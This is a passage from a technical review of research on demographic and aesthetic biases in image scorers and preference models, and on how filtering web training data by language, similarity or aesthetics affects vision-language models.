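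It is harder to find out why the model scores one page as more educational than another. The instructions set the criteria, but how the model applies them depends on its training, which includes web text that earlier filters selected. That training mixes the judgments of millions of writers with those of the annotators who helped train the model.

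## Tests that change one attribute of an image at a time

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested text filters by changing a page's style and keeping its information. Researchers can test image scores similarly with counterfactual images, which are sets of pictures that differ, as far as possible, in only one attribute. If two pictures differ only in the person's gender, any difference in score has to come from that. The audits of LAP and of the similarity filter compared pictures that differ in many ways. Four studies from 2026 used counterfactual images, or something close to them, to test LAP and the newer preference models.

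Ordinary photographs are a poor substitute. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, trained a small network to guess the gender of the person in a photograph from nothing but a list of the objects in it. On four standard test collections it was right 71% to 81% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The team then blacked out a tenth of the objects in each photograph and measured CLIP's gender bias again. For ViT-B/32 the result changed by 16.6% on average, although the people in the pictures were the same. (These are changes relative to the original bias, so a small bias can produce a large percentage.)

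### Making pictures that match

Researchers cannot photograph the same person as both a man and a woman, so they have to create the images. Image generators produced every image in two of the test sets behind the 2026 results.

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, used a generator that turns a list of numbers into a face. They found directions in the space of those numbers that change a face's race or gender, and moved 100 starting faces along them to make six versions of each, one male and one female for each of East Asian, Black and White. They also varied pose, age, expression and lighting, which gave 10,200 images. They whited out everything except the head. Nine people rated each image for attributes such as skin tone, gender and age, and for how fake it looked. Later studies call the set CausalFace.

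For *SocialCounterfactuals*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) generated pictures of people at work. They gave Stable Diffusion captions like "A photo of an Asian female doctor" and used a technique that keeps the layout of the picture steady while the words for race and gender change. They generated 5.4 million images and kept about 171,000. Much of the selection relied on CLIP. A picture needed a minimum similarity to its caption, and a set stayed only if CLIP could detect the intended race or gender in enough of its pictures. The test images were therefore partly selected with a model related to the scorers under test, and the first Stable Diffusion was trained on images that LAP scored 5 or more.

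The alternative is to edit real photographs. For *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues took 48 photographs of people in six occupations and used a Google image model to redraw only the face in ten combinations of race and gender, keeping the clothes, background and lighting the same. They tested general-purpose vision-language models, not aesthetic scorers. The models tended to pick the men as the higher earners and the women as safer to approach, so the direction of the bias depended on the question.

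All of these methods can change more than intended. One version of a face may have earrings that the other lacks, or a slightly different smile. Such changes can matter. Hausladen and Knott (2024) found in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* that, for generated faces, expression affects CLIP's judgments of people more than age does, and lighting affects them about as much as age.

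### Race, gender and occupation

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, scored the pictures in CausalFace, SocialCounterfactuals and a third set, PAIRS. They used CLIP and three preference models: ImageReward, HPSv2 (which they shorten to HPS) and PickScore, which learned from the Pick-a-Pic choices. A fifth scorer, VQAScore, asks a question-answering model whether the picture shows what the caption describes and uses the probability of a "yes". For each scorer, test set and caption they fitted a regression:

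score ≈ β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender)

β₁ is the score difference between races, β₂ is the score difference between women and men, and β₃ measures how the gender difference varies by race. The team rescaled all scores to the same average and spread, so the coefficients are comparable across scorers. If a scorer responded only to picture quality, and the pictures matched perfectly, all three coefficients would be close to zero.

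Captions that name an occupation produced the widest gaps between scores for male and female faces, accounting for an average of 27 of the 30 captions with the largest gaps. The gaps also followed the American labour market, with male faces scoring higher for occupations where most workers are men and female faces scoring higher where most are women. The only exceptions were a substantial number of mostly female occupations for which male faces still scored higher.

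These gaps were widest in CausalFace, where each picture shows a head on a white background, so a scorer matching it to "a photo of a pilot" can use only the face. The gaps were smaller in SocialCounterfactuals, where the pictures also show uniforms and workplaces. Web photographs are more like the latter, so the smaller gaps are probably the better guide to what a filter would do.

To compare races, the team ranked the versions of each picture by score. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest even when the caption was unflattering, such as "a photo of a dishonest person", so a stereotype about who is honest doesn't easily explain the ranking. VQAScore's rankings fit a stereotype better, with White people highest for flattering captions and much lower for unflattering ones. CLIP generally ranked Black people last.

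The team ran a separate regression for every scorer, set and caption, so about one coefficient in twenty would look significant by chance. Patterns that recur across sets are therefore stronger evidence than any single result. The published regressions leave out LAP, which the team used only in its second experiment.

### Pushing a picture towards a higher score

That experiment asked what happens when a scorer steers a generator. An image generator starts from random noise and turns it into a picture. A method called ReNO leaves the generator G alone and adjusts the noise ε, step by step, to raise the score R for the caption p:

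ε* = arg max R(G(ε, p), p)

Abdel Magid and colleagues wanted to start from pictures of different groups without naming the group in the caption, so they searched for noise that would produce, for example, a Black woman from the caption "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". They then ran ReNO for 100 steps with each scorer. To label the people before and after these steps, they compared each picture's CLIP embedding with average embeddings from the Chicago Face Database, which Hong and colleagues also used to label faces in CommonPool.

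With ImageReward or HPSv2 as the scorer, more than 80% of the pictures of Black people ended up labelled White. Across all non-White groups, the share that changed to White was 89.2% for HPSv2, 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Pictures that started as White almost always stayed White. Optimising also changed women to men in more than 39% of cases with ImageReward and 26% with CLIP.

The drift depends on whether the search raises or lowers the score. When the team searched for lower scores, people mostly kept their race, and with HPSv2 and ImageReward some changed to Black. This largely answers the objection that the starting noise was unusual. The generators rarely draw a Black woman when asked for a doctor, so any disturbance might send the picture back to the generator's default.

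The experiment has other limits. The search for starting noise sometimes failed, so the groups were unequal in size. CLIP guided that search and also labelled the results. The team used ReNO's default strengths, which differ by scorer, so the gap between 89% and 36% doesn't measure how much more biased HPSv2 is than CLIP. A filter is also less extreme because it only chooses among existing pictures, so these percentages aren't rejection rates.

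The same method sexualised pictures of women more often than pictures of men. The effect was strongest with PickScore, where the share of pictures that an automatic detector flagged rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. LAP and ImageReward showed a similar gap with SD-Turbo, one of the three generators.

### Lighter and darker skin

Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, changed only skin lightness. (This is a different Xu from the lead author of ImageReward.) The test used 210 real photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces with race labels, and 54 faces generated with SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion. Xu made the skin in each picture lighter or darker by 5, 10 or 15 points on L*, a lightness scale from 0 to 100, and left every other pixel unchanged. LAP, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward then scored all the versions, with "a photo"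 as the caption for the scorers that need one.

Xu compares each edited version with the original and calculates two numbers. The fidelity index measures how far the score falls when the skin is made lighter or darker. The asymmetry measures whether lighter or darker versions score higher, and a negative value means that darker versions do.

A third measure imitates what users of image generators do. From four candidate versions, Xu picked the one with the highest score and measured how much its skin tone differed from that of a randomly chosen one. The unit is the individual typology angle, a dermatologists' measure that is higher for lighter skin:

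ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

where b* is how yellow the skin is. Values marked with an asterisk are not distinguishable from zero.

| Scorer | Asymmetry, generated faces | Asymmetry, real faces | Drift, generated faces | Drift, real faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAP | −0.211 | +0.032 | −26.1° | +0.2°* |
| PickScore | −0.051* | −0.008* | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| HPSv2 | −0.0027 | +0.0022 | −14.3° | +4.3° |
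| ImageReward | +0.014* | +0.016* | −0.2°* | −1.3°* |

On generated faces, LAP seems to favour darker skin strongly. Picking the highest-scoring of four images darkens the skin by about one step on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, the standard classification of skin types. On real faces, the asymmetry is six and a half times smaller and favours lighter skin, and the shift disappears. An asymmetry of 0.032 is tiny compared with the gaps between LAP's usual thresholds, which are a quarter of a point or more.

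Among the other scorers, PickScore still favours slightly darker skin when used to pick the best of four real faces, and HPSv2 still favours slightly lighter skin.

Xu attributes LAP's result on generated faces to differences in how SDXL renders light and dark skin, but that can't be the whole explanation, because each comparison is between versions of one picture. SDXL's faces may share a flaw, perhaps too much light, that darkening corrects. The 54 faces also come from only nine combinations of scene and random seed, so the effective sample is smaller than 54.

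#### The fidelity reading

For photographs of real faces, LAP and PickScore scored the original higher than versions with lighter or darker skin. Xu calls this a fidelity preference, meaning that the score falls when someone alters the photograph in either direction.

To check whether the effect was specific to skin, Xu ran a placebo test that applied the same lightness changes to everything except the skin. The penalty was 0.81 times as large as for skin with LAP and 1.22 times as large with PickScore, and neither difference was statistically significant. So these two scorers penalize altering the photograph in general rather than altering skin specifically.

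Two more placebos, blurring the picture and rotating its colours, show that "fidelity" is too broad a name for what the four scorers share. LAP penalised blur about six times as much as changes in skin tone. PickScore gave strongly blurred pictures higher scores, ImageReward did the same for pictures with rotated colours, and HPSv2 penalised none of the changes. Only LAP showed the penalty in all four tests. The word may also mislead because a scorer processes one picture at a time, with no original for comparison. It can only respond to signs of editing, such as a face that no longer matches the light around it.

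Xu cites in support Taylor and colleagues' description of LAP as a measure of photorealism, but a scorer can give a badly retouched photograph a low score without scoring photographs higher than prints or paintings.

The design also cannot detect score differences between people, because it compares each person only with edited versions of the same photograph. If LAP gave every photograph of a Black person half a point less, the test would not detect it. Xu accepts this limit and writes that the results neither confirm nor refute findings about racial categories.

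Xu tested whether the penalty varies among FairFace's seven groups, using 30 photographs from each. For LAP, the two most different groups differed significantly (p = 0.014), but they were one of 21 possible pairs, and a test across all seven groups found no significant difference. Only HPSv2 varied reliably among the groups. It tended to give higher scores to lighter versions of White and Middle Eastern faces and to darker versions of Black faces.

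Few attributes can be tested this cleanly. Xu also tried to vary body width by stretching the torso in generated pictures, and scores again fell whether the torso became wider or narrower. But the scores correlated with the amount of distortion (−0.40) and not with body width (0.004), so the test revealed nothing about body shape. Hair, age and facial features present the same problem, because changing them takes more than shifting one number per pixel.

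### Attractive faces

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) first had 47 participants each rank 20 groups of four faces. The team asked some participants to rank by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, as the team revealed afterwards. After ranking the faces, everyone rated each one for attractiveness from 0 to 100.

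The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each group, on the assumption that they were about equally good as images. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge quality (p = 0.0018) rather than aesthetics (p = 0.0006).

The association was stronger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028). This matters for how developers collect ratings, but the evidence is fairly weak. The test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.056, just above the usual cutoff. Participants also rated the faces after ranking them, so they may have given higher ratings to the faces they had already chosen.

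Mannering and colleagues then estimated how this could affect a leaderboard that ranks image generators by users' votes. Many such leaderboards use Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser. The team used the participants' rankings to simulate comparisons between less attractive real faces (average rating 34) and more attractive generated ones (68). Over 10,000 runs, the generated faces ended up about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three. The lead was 117 points with the quality instruction and 131 with the aesthetic one, so the wording made only a modest difference here.

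In the opposite match-up, more attractive real faces led generated ones by only 12 points. The attractiveness gap was also much smaller, about 10 points instead of 34, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The researchers chose the match-ups to show that a leaderboard can be distorted, and don't claim to have measured how much a real one is.

#### Forty edited attributes

To test the scorers, Mannering and colleagues edited 100 CelebA-HQ portraits with a model that can strengthen or weaken one labelled attribute at a time. CelebA has 40 of these labels, including "young", "blond hair" and "attractive". They made four edits per attribute for each portrait, 16,000 pictures in all. They then correlated the strength of each edit with the score, using the caption "a photo of a face".

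| Scorer | Correlation with "attractive" | Attribute with the strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | attractive |
| PickScore | 0.64 | attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | attractive |
| MPS, a 2024 preference model | 0.49 | attractive |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| LAP | not in its top five | blond hair (0.37) |
| CLIP | not in its top five | heavy makeup (−0.33) |

ImageReward's raters judged how well each picture matched the text, its fidelity and its harmlessness, and their instructions did not mention taste. Mannering and colleagues think this may explain ImageReward's lower correlation, which would fit the result on wording. ImageReward also differs from the other models in several other ways, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

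The experiment used LAP and CLIP as controls, on the grounds that neither learned from human preference data. LAP did learn from people's ratings of how good pictures were, but not from choices between two pictures. The kind of judgment may matter more than whether people were involved. When a rater chooses between two pictures from the same prompt, the face may be the main difference between them, while the average rating of a contest photograph also reflects its subject and lighting.

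The researchers found no clear pattern in LAP's correlations. The published table gives only the top five attributes for each scorer, and LAP's fifth has a correlation of −0.31, so its correlation with "attractive" could be close to ImageReward's 0.30. LAP's top five are blond hair, a pointy nose, earrings, arched eyebrows and no moustache. Most of these are more common in pictures of women, which fits the higher pass rate of captions that mention women, though five modest correlations are weak evidence.

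The edits did not perfectly isolate single attributes. PickScore correlated almost as strongly with "young" (0.56) and "oval face" (0.55) as with "attractive", probably because these edits change some of the same features. The team therefore also tested HPSv3 on real portraits. Its scores correlated at 0.35 with attractiveness labels in CelebA-HQ and in SCUT-FBP5500, a collection of faces rated for beauty. Among all 40 CelebA labels, "attractive" was the best predictor of HPSv3's score by a wide margin. On images that five generators made from detailed prompts, the correlations for the four most affected models ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. The bias is therefore present in ordinary use, but weaker than the edited portraits suggest.

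The attractiveness labels also reflect the taste of the people who rated the faces, so a correlation with "attractive" is partly a correlation with what those raters found attractive. *Analysis of Bias in Deep Learning Facial Beauty Regressors* (2025) compares a model trained on SCUT-FBP5500 with one trained on MEBeauty, a more ethnically varied collection, by running both on FairFace. The SCUT-FBP5500 model gave Southeast Asian faces the lowest average score (0.455) and Middle Eastern faces the highest (0.500). The MEBeauty model gave Black faces the lowest (0.525) and East Asian faces the highest (0.563).

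Mannering and colleagues also used ReNO with HPSv2.1 as the scorer, which is supposed to reward images for matching the prompt. The prompt was "a photo of an unattractive face". Faces from one generator, PixArt-α, initially scored 0.15 out of 1 on the team's attractiveness predictor, but averaged 0.87 after 20 steps.

### Pictures made ugly on request

Guo and colleagues tested the same conflict directly, using 300 captions of everyday scenes. They had a language model rewrite each caption to ask for two to four qualities that people usually mark down, such as bad lighting, clashing colours or a negative mood. Ten image generators drew a picture from each original caption and another from each rewritten one. They then gave the scorers the rewritten caption with both pictures and counted how often the better match got the higher score. A language model decided which picture matched better,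 and its decisions agreed well with people's (a weighted kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement).

| Scorer | How often the better match scored higher |
|---|---|
| BLIP-L | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS (first version) | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP, the general image-text models that several of the preference models build on, identified the better match most of the time, so the captions weren't too difficult. The preference models did worse than both, and each new version of HPS did worse than the one before. The picture from the rewritten caption was the right answer in roughly nine pairs out of ten, and a scorer that always chose it would have beaten every preference model in the table. The gap between the preference models and CLIP and BLIP therefore matters more than the high scores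 themselves.

These pairs differ in many ways at once. Another of the team's experiments comes closer to changing a single attribute. Nano Banana, a Google image model, generated a happy scene and then edited only the emotion. When the caption described an angry person, HPSv3 scored the angry version higher just 19% of the time. For fear and sadness, it scored the matching version higher 32% and 44% of the time. The rates for anger, fear and sadness were 70%, 64% and 88% for HPSv2, and 96%, 79% and 95% for BLIP.

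The team also tested 2,928 real photographs from AVA, a set of contest photographs, that used grain, blur or odd exposure on purpose. They used a newer generator, Z-Image Turbo, to make a clean version of each scene. Even when the caption specified the flaw, HPSv3 scored the clean version 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale from about 0 to 15. For photographs that imitate worn film, the gap was 13.2 points.

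That comparison changes two attributes at once, because the clean pictures are also generated. HPSv3 appears to reward the polish of recent generators in its own right. About 10,000 real paintings, many with no deliberate ugliness, averaged 5.86, lower than the pictures from most modern generators. So the 5.90 points probably combine a penalty for grain and blur with a bonus for looking generated.

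Guo and colleagues don't call this a malfunction, because the preference models do what their developers built them to do. Abdel Magid and colleagues note that HPSv2's raters were told to put image quality ahead of the match with the text. The results matter most to developers who use these scores to check whether a picture follows its caption.

Guo and colleagues did not test LAP. LAP does not process the caption, so it would give a deliberately blurred photograph the same score whether or not the caption specified blur.

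### Where the results conflict

Abdel Magid and colleagues found that ImageReward strongly favours White people, while Xu found that its scores hardly change with skin lightness. Both findings can be true, because race in a picture also involves hair and facial features, which Xu did not change. The two studies also used different captions, which affect ImageReward's scores. PickScore slightly favoured darker skin in Xu's test, but when Mannering and colleagues trained a face generator to score highly on PickScore, non-White faces often turned White.

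The studies agree that HPSv2 leans towards lighter skin on real photographs, and their results match more closely than Xu suggests. Xu calls HPSv2 practically insensitive because its numbers are about 90 times smaller than LAP's, but HPSv2's scores also vary much less. In Mannering and colleagues' ReNO experiment, HPSv2.1 scores for faces from any one generator had a standard deviation of only about 0.01 to 0.02. An asymmetry of 0.0022 is roughly a tenth to a quarter of that, which may be why HPSv2 shifted skin tone by 4.3 degrees when it picked the best of four.

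Xu's warning about generated faces applies to Abdel Magid and colleagues' results, since all three of their test sets are synthetic. But the distortion Xu measured can't explain their main finding, because HPSv2 leaned towards darker skin on generated faces and still ranked White people highest. The finding could instead arise if the generators draw White faces more convincingly than others and the scorers reward convincing pictures. CausalFace comes with people's ratings of how fake each face looks, so researchers could add those ratings to the regression and see whether the racial gaps shrink. They could also run the same scorers on Chen and colleagues' edited photographs.

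The studies disagree more clearly about gender. ReNO turned women into men with ImageReward and CLIP, but men into women with HPSv2.1. In 300 portraits that Mannering and colleagues optimised, 61 people changed from male to female and 3 from female to male. The studies used different scorers and different captions, which named occupations in one study and only a face in the other.

CLIP's results are consistent across both studies. When Mannering and colleagues made portraits more masculine, CLIP's similarity to "a photo of a face" rose (a correlation of 0.28), and it fell when they added makeup or lipstick. Better captions might have explained the gap between male and female faces in CommonPool, but this test used the same caption for every picture, so CLIP itself probably causes part of that gap. The evidence is limited to one caption and one set of edited celebrity portraits.

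LAP has had less testing than the preference models. Xu tests skin lightness, and Mannering and colleagues test facial attributes in celebrity portraits. None of the four studies reports LAP's scores for matched pictures of people of different races.

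## What training on filtered data does to models

A filter can throw out most of a group's pictures without harming the model, as long as the model can learn the same things from the rest. To check this, researchers have to train models on differently filtered data and compare them. Several teams have done this for models that recognise images. The evidence on image generators is weaker, because much of it comes from finished products whose training data outsiders can't inspect.

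### The case for filtering

Gadre and colleagues tested each of their DataComp models on 38 tasks without further training, which is called zero-shot testing. On ImageNet, the model embeds a picture and the names of 1,000 kinds of object, and its answer is the name whose embedding is closest to the picture's.

With the largest pool, the similarity filter raised ImageNet accuracy by about four points to 76.4%, and adding the filter that keeps clusters near ImageNet pictures raised it to 79.2%. OpenAI's CLIP scores 75.5% with the same compute, and a model trained on LAION-2B-en scores 73.1%. The average over all 38 tasks rose less, from 62.1% to 65.0% with the first filter and 66.3% with both.

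Filtering helps partly by reducing the compute needed for training. On the smallest pool, 12.8 million pairs, the top-30% filter raised ImageNet accuracy from 2.5% to 5.1%. When training ran ten times longer, the whole pool did better than the filtered part (10.2% against 8.8%), probably because the model had run out of new pairs in the filtered part. On a pool ten times larger, a similar filter still helped after the longer training (43.6% against 37.0%).

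Gadre and colleagues also compared LAION-2B-en with LAION-A, a subset of about 900 million pairs that had passed LAION's aesthetic filter. The model trained on LAION-A did better on ImageNet (61.1% against 58.5%) but worse on average over the 38 tasks (50.5% against 51.5%). LAION had also removed duplicate images from LAION-A, so the aesthetic filter may not have caused either difference. Still, it seems that a developer can drop more than half of the pairs on aesthetic grounds and lose little recognition accuracy.

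### What ImageNet accuracy rewards

ImageNet is an odd benchmark for a worldwide dataset. These tests use English class names, and about 53% of ImageNet's pictures come from the United States and Great Britain, so a filter that favours English captions and Western scenes will tend to do well. DataComp's best filter also used ImageNet's own pictures to decide what to keep, which makes the training data resemble the test. This isn't cheating, because the team had removed near-copies of the test images.

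Gadre and colleagues point out that ImageNet accuracy has a correlation of 0.99 with the average over their 38 tasks. That average measures little about geographic differences, since only two of the tasks were designed to compare households or regions. The two are Dollar Street, which has photographs of household items from homes around the world, labelled with family income, and GeoDE, which has photographs of everyday objects taken by people in six world regions. On Dollar Street, models with higher average accuracy also had a larger gap between the average and the poorest group, but this pattern did not appear on GeoDE.

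### Training on English captions only

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained models on three versions of WebLI, Google's private collection of image-text pairs. One version had only English captions, one had captions in all languages, and one had all the pictures with every caption translated into English. They trained three models on each version, and each model processed 10 billion pairs. The models were SigLIP models, which work like CLIP but use a different loss function.

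The table gives accuracy in percent. For the last row, the team gave a simple classifier 25 example pictures per country and used it to predict where other pictures came from, based only on the model's image embeddings.

| Test | English only | All languages | All, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Household items (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
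| Everyday objects (GeoDE) | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Country of a GeoDE picture | 23.2 | 37.1 | 36.5 |

The model trained only on English did best on ImageNet and worst on everything else. It labeled the Milad Tower in Tehran as Toronto's CN Tower, and the cathedral in São Paulo as a basilica in Montreal. The largest difference is in the last row, on a test that doesn't depend on captions, so the English-only model had learned less about what different countries look like.

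The gains on household items and everyday objects are small, and without translation they are within the noise. On Dollar Street, the English-only models recognised 29.9% of the items from families with less than $200 a month and 62.4% of those from the richest group, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated data from all languages, the gap was 27.4 points. Accuracy rose for pictures from Africa and South America and fell for those from Europe and North America. About five-sixths of the income gap remained, so the English rule accounts for at most a small part of it.

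Developers can use both English and global data. Training on five parts English data to one part translated global data gave an ImageNet accuracy of 70.3%, practically the same as English data alone, and raised landmark accuracy from 43.8% to 46.4%. Training on global data first and switching to English for the last sixth of the run gave a similar result.

Learned similarity filters overlap with English-only rules. In CommonPool, the similarity filter raised the English share from about a third to more than half. Pouget and colleagues repeated the comparison on data that had passed a similarity filter, which removed about 60% of the pairs. Translated global data still beat English-only data on Dollar Street (by 2.2 points) and on landmarks (by 2.5), but no longer on everyday objects. Their filter used an internal model trained on global data, so the test doesn't measure the effect of CLIP's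 preference for English.

### Translating captions before filtering

Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing the filter itself in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*. They translated the captions of 128 million image-text pairs from DataComp's pool into English with an open translation model, reran the similarity filter, and trained a CLIP model on the pairs it kept.

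They scored the pairs with a data filtering network (DFN), a CLIP-style model trained specifically to filter data. The public version was trained on two collections of web captions and 15 million pairs from Shutterstock, so stock-photo sellers also influenced which captions it scores highly.

| Training data | Pairs (millions) | ImageNet (%) | GeoDE, worst region (%) | Average of 38 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
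| English captions only, filtered | 16.0 | 28.3 | 66.6 | 32.7 |
| Original captions, filtered | 25.6 | 31.6 | 68.8 | 35.0 |
| The same pictures, captions translated afterwards | 25.6 | 30.4 | 66.8 | 33.1 |
| Captions translated, then filtered | 25.6 | 32.9 | 70.9 | 35.9 |
| Second and fourth rows combined | 51.2 | 33.6 | 72.5 | 36.1 |

The third and fourth rows both use translated captions and the same number of pairs, and differ only in when the filter ran. Translating the captions after filtering made the model worse, perhaps because the translations contain errors. Translating them before filtering changed about a third of the pictures that got through, and the model improved on every measure in the table. So the filter had been rejecting useful pictures because of the language of their captions. The result was similar with OpenAI's CLIP as the filter.

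A model trained on the top 30% of translated pairs was 4.2 points more accurate on GeoDE, on average, than one trained on the top 30% of original pairs, and 5.5 points more accurate on its pictures from Africa. Europe had the second-largest gain. African languages make up only a small part of the training data, so the gain for Africa can't come mainly from captions in those languages. Nguyen and colleagues did not expect that gain.

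Global data lowered ImageNet accuracy in Pouget's experiment and raised it in Nguyen's, most likely because the supply of good English pairs differed. Google had billions to train on, while the best English-only set in Nguyen's pool had 16 million pairs, which the model went through eight times. A developer who is short of data gains on every test by including more languages, but one with plenty may lose a point or two on ImageNet.

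### Training without a quality filter

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google tried to avoid the choice by using far more data. They trained SigLIP models on random samples of 1 and 10 billion pairs and on the full 100 billion, with no quality or language filter. They did remove harmful images with a Google classifier, so one learned scorer still filtered this dataset.

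Going from 10 to 100 billion pairs hardly helped on the standard tests. The largest model's ImageNet error fell only from 25.6% to 24.9%, while its error in guessing the country of a Dollar Street picture from a few examples fell from 59.1% to 53.7%. With the same compute, a smaller model got 41.7% of these pictures right after one pass over 100 billion different pairs, against 35.9% after ten passes over 10 billion. The extra data helps most with rare things because they appear only a few times even in billions of pairs.

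Wang and colleagues also trained on filtered data and conclude that CLIP filtering reduces cultural diversity even at this scale. This is the most direct claim in the literature that the similarity filter harms models, but the CLIP-filtered set of 5 billion pairs differs from the raw data in language as well as similarity score, because all its alt-text is in English. Pouget's results suggest that the English-only rule alone would cause some of the loss.

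Meta's MetaCLIP 2, also from 2025, uses neither an English filter nor a CLIP filter. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) compares it with SigLIP 2, Google's successor to SigLIP, on matching pictures with captions. MetaCLIP 2 ranked the right match first more often in all five widely used languages below.

| Language | MetaCLIP 2 (%) | SigLIP 2 (%) |
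|---|---|---|
| English | 50.9 | 47.5 |
| French | 71.5 | 64.9 |
| German | 76.2 | 21.8 |
| Spanish | 62.5 | 48.4 |
| Chinese | 61.7 | 50.4 |

Its lead is smallest in English, as one would expect if its training data were more varied. But the two models differ in much more than their filters, and SigLIP 2's German score is so far below its others that something other than the training data may be wrong. The rows can't be compared with each other either. Pouget and colleagues found that in a standard test of this kind, the non-English captions described the pictures in more detail, which makes them easier to match.

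### Balancing the data

Another approach keeps the filter but adjusts the mix of pictures. In a crude version, Gadre and colleagues ran an object detector over 128 million pictures and built a training set with equal numbers from each of about 1,200 categories. ImageNet accuracy fell from 17.6% to 3.8%. They had to repeat the same pictures many times to fill the rare categories. Training probably treated copies in the same batch as mismatched pairs and pushed them away from their own captions.

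Wang and colleagues had more success with a smaller change. They raised seven languages, including Bengali, Maori and Telugu, from between 0.001% and 0.267% of the data to 1% each, and left the other 93% of the mix as it was. Results improved for those languages and on the cultural tests, and changed little for languages with plenty of data.

Balancing can also target gender. Google's researchers measure representation bias, roughly how much more readily a model connects pictures with one gender than with the other. Wang and colleagues found that training on 100 billion pairs did not reduce it. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a model trained on data that the developers had adjusted to remove such bias. It scored 7.3, compared with 35.5 for the first SigLIP of the same size. The developers changed other parts of the training too, but no other explanation for so large a drop is obvious. The income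 gap on Dollar Street barely moved, from 32.0 points to 31.1. Balancing improved the attribute that the developers had chosen to balance.

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* tests whether 131 released CLIP models place some groups closer to pleasant words and pictures than others. The training dataset predicted the results better than the model's size or design did. Models trained on data chosen by a DFN had the strongest associations, with a coefficient of 0.61 relative to models trained on CC12M, a small, hand-tuned dataset. The coefficients for most of the other large datasets, including LAION's and DataComp's, were between 0.31 and 0.40. These results may be weaker evidence against learned filters than they first seem.

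The measure pools tests about race, gender and age with tests of whether a model associates flowers with pleasantness more than insects, and musical instruments more than weapons, so it is less alarming than it sounds. Those harmless associations were stronger in models that did better on ordinary tasks, and DFN data tends to produce good models, so some of the DFN coefficient may reflect how capable the models are. The models also weren't trained for this comparison, so any other difference between the projects could contribute.

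### From preference data to video

The experiments so far concern models that match pictures with text. The closest equivalent for generators is a study of tuning, where developers use a preference model to adjust a finished generator. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traced bias from the human choices in Pick-a-Pic and in HPSv2's data, through the preference models trained on those choices, to a video generator tuned on the preference models' scores.

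They wrote prompts for 42 activities, such as "a person is baking cookies", with and without a stated ethnicity. Three vision-language models labelled the gender and ethnicity of the person in 16 frames of each video, and the team combined the labels because single models had been unreliable.

Both sets of human choices favoured White people and were uneven on gender. The preference models learned and exaggerated these biases, and tuning passed them on to the videos, which showed more people of whichever gender the preference model favoured. Tuning also made each person's apparent gender and ethnicity steadier from frame to frame, which is normally a sign of quality but here also made the stereotypes more consistent.

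The best evidence of cause comes from a further experiment, in which Cai and colleagues built preference datasets with a chosen mix of genders and ethnicities, trained new preference models on them, and found that they could steer the generator's output toward that mix. They started from the same generator each time, so the preference data must have made the difference.

How much of this applies to filtering is uncertain. Some developers filter training data with preference models, and the same leanings would then affect which pictures get in. But tuning, like optimising a single image, is more extreme than filtering, so a filter probably has a smaller effect in the same direction. The labels are also a weak point, since every person had to be labelled as a man or a woman and as a member of one of seven ethnic groups.

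### What finished generators draw

Most research on image generators examines only their output. *CuRe* tests whether generators can draw 300 cultural objects from 64 countries, starting with a prompt that gives only the object's name and then adding information step by step. One generator drew a bank when the prompt was "banku", the name of a Ghanaian dumpling. It drew a man when the prompt also mentioned Ghana, and it drew food only when the prompt said that banku is a dumpling. People who identify as Ghanaian said that even this was a generic dumpling, but the generator had no such trouble with pierogi.

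The researchers blame the rarity of these objects in web data. A similarity filter could make them even rarer if it rejects pictures of banku because CLIP represents the word poorly, but banku would be rare in English-language web data even without a filter.

*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examines beauty in AI-generated images. Women and non-binary people who use social media rated 1,200 images generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, an open model from Freepik. The raters saw lighter skin in 86.5% of the images and judged 74% of the people to be in a younger age group.

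The prompts may explain part of this, because they were built from descriptions of appearance. The eye colours in the published example are blue, green, grey, brown and brownish black, and a generator asked for green eyes will mostly draw pale people. Raters also found explicit content in 22% of the pictures, although F-Lite's developers trained it only on images considered safe for work, so evidently a model can still produce what was removed from its training data.

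In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026 for people of different ethnicities, nationalities and occupations, without mentioning looks. This produced 51,300 faces, and 550 American adults rated a sample of them. They found the faces from all 23 generators with enough pictures more attractive than photographs of real people, by 0.3 to 2.1 points on a seven-point scale.

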